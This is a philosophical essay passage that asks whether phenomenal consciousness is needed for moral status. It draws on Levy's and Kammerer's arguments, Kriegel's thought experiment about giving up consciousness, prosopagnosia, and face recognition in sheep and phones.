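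Many philosophers would reply that nothing can matter to a creature unless it has phenomenal consciousness. In *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, Levy (2024) discusses a thought experiment that Charles Siewert introduced and Uriah Kriegel adapted. God offers you a life in which you achieve everything you want if you give up all phenomenal consciousness, while your thinking and behaviour stay the same. Kriegel thinks the loss would be as bad for him as being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy suspects that this intuition is partly a product of its time. He suggests that the Greeks of Homer's poems valued glory so highly that they might have accepted the offer for their own sakes, though he admits he is no expert on them.

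Levy isn't fully convinced by illusionism, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He points out that the features supposed to make phenomenal consciousness special, such as privacy, also belong to access consciousness, in which information is available to many of a creature's systems. If he is thinking about giraffes, nobody else has that particular thought, whether or not there is anything it is like to have it. He also argues that if phenomenal consciousness alone protected a being from being sacrificed for others, mice would have the same protection as people, and it would be wrong for farmers to set traps to save a grain store. His arguments show that other things may also contribute to a creature's moral status, but he allows that phenomenal consciousness may still contribute, and finds pain the most convincing case.

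Levy gives the example of friendship, whose value may depend partly on a feeling of warmth, and asks whether that feeling has to be phenomenally conscious. People with prosopagnosia can't use their emotional response to a familiar face to recognise the person, which suggests to him that the response isn't conscious. FE's case makes this less clear, because FE's response evidently guided his choices about trust, although that doesn't tell us whether it felt like anything.

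In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues from materialism that phenomenal consciousness has no special moral significance. According to Levy, Kammerer adds that if introspection misleads us, we cannot know how phenomenally conscious different species are, and that an ethics that gives weight to animals' desires need not appeal to phenomenal consciousness. A critic could answer that a desire matters only if its satisfaction or frustration feels like something, which would raise the dispute about Kriegel's offer again in another form.

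If desires do count on their own, recognising a face can still be useful evidence, because what the animal does next can reveal what it wants. A sheep that picks out its handler's photograph for a food reward shows that it can identify her and wants the food. If it also went to her when there was nothing to eat, that would suggest it wanted her company. A phone recognises its owner just as reliably, but it only unlocks, which doesn't suggest that it wanted to see her.
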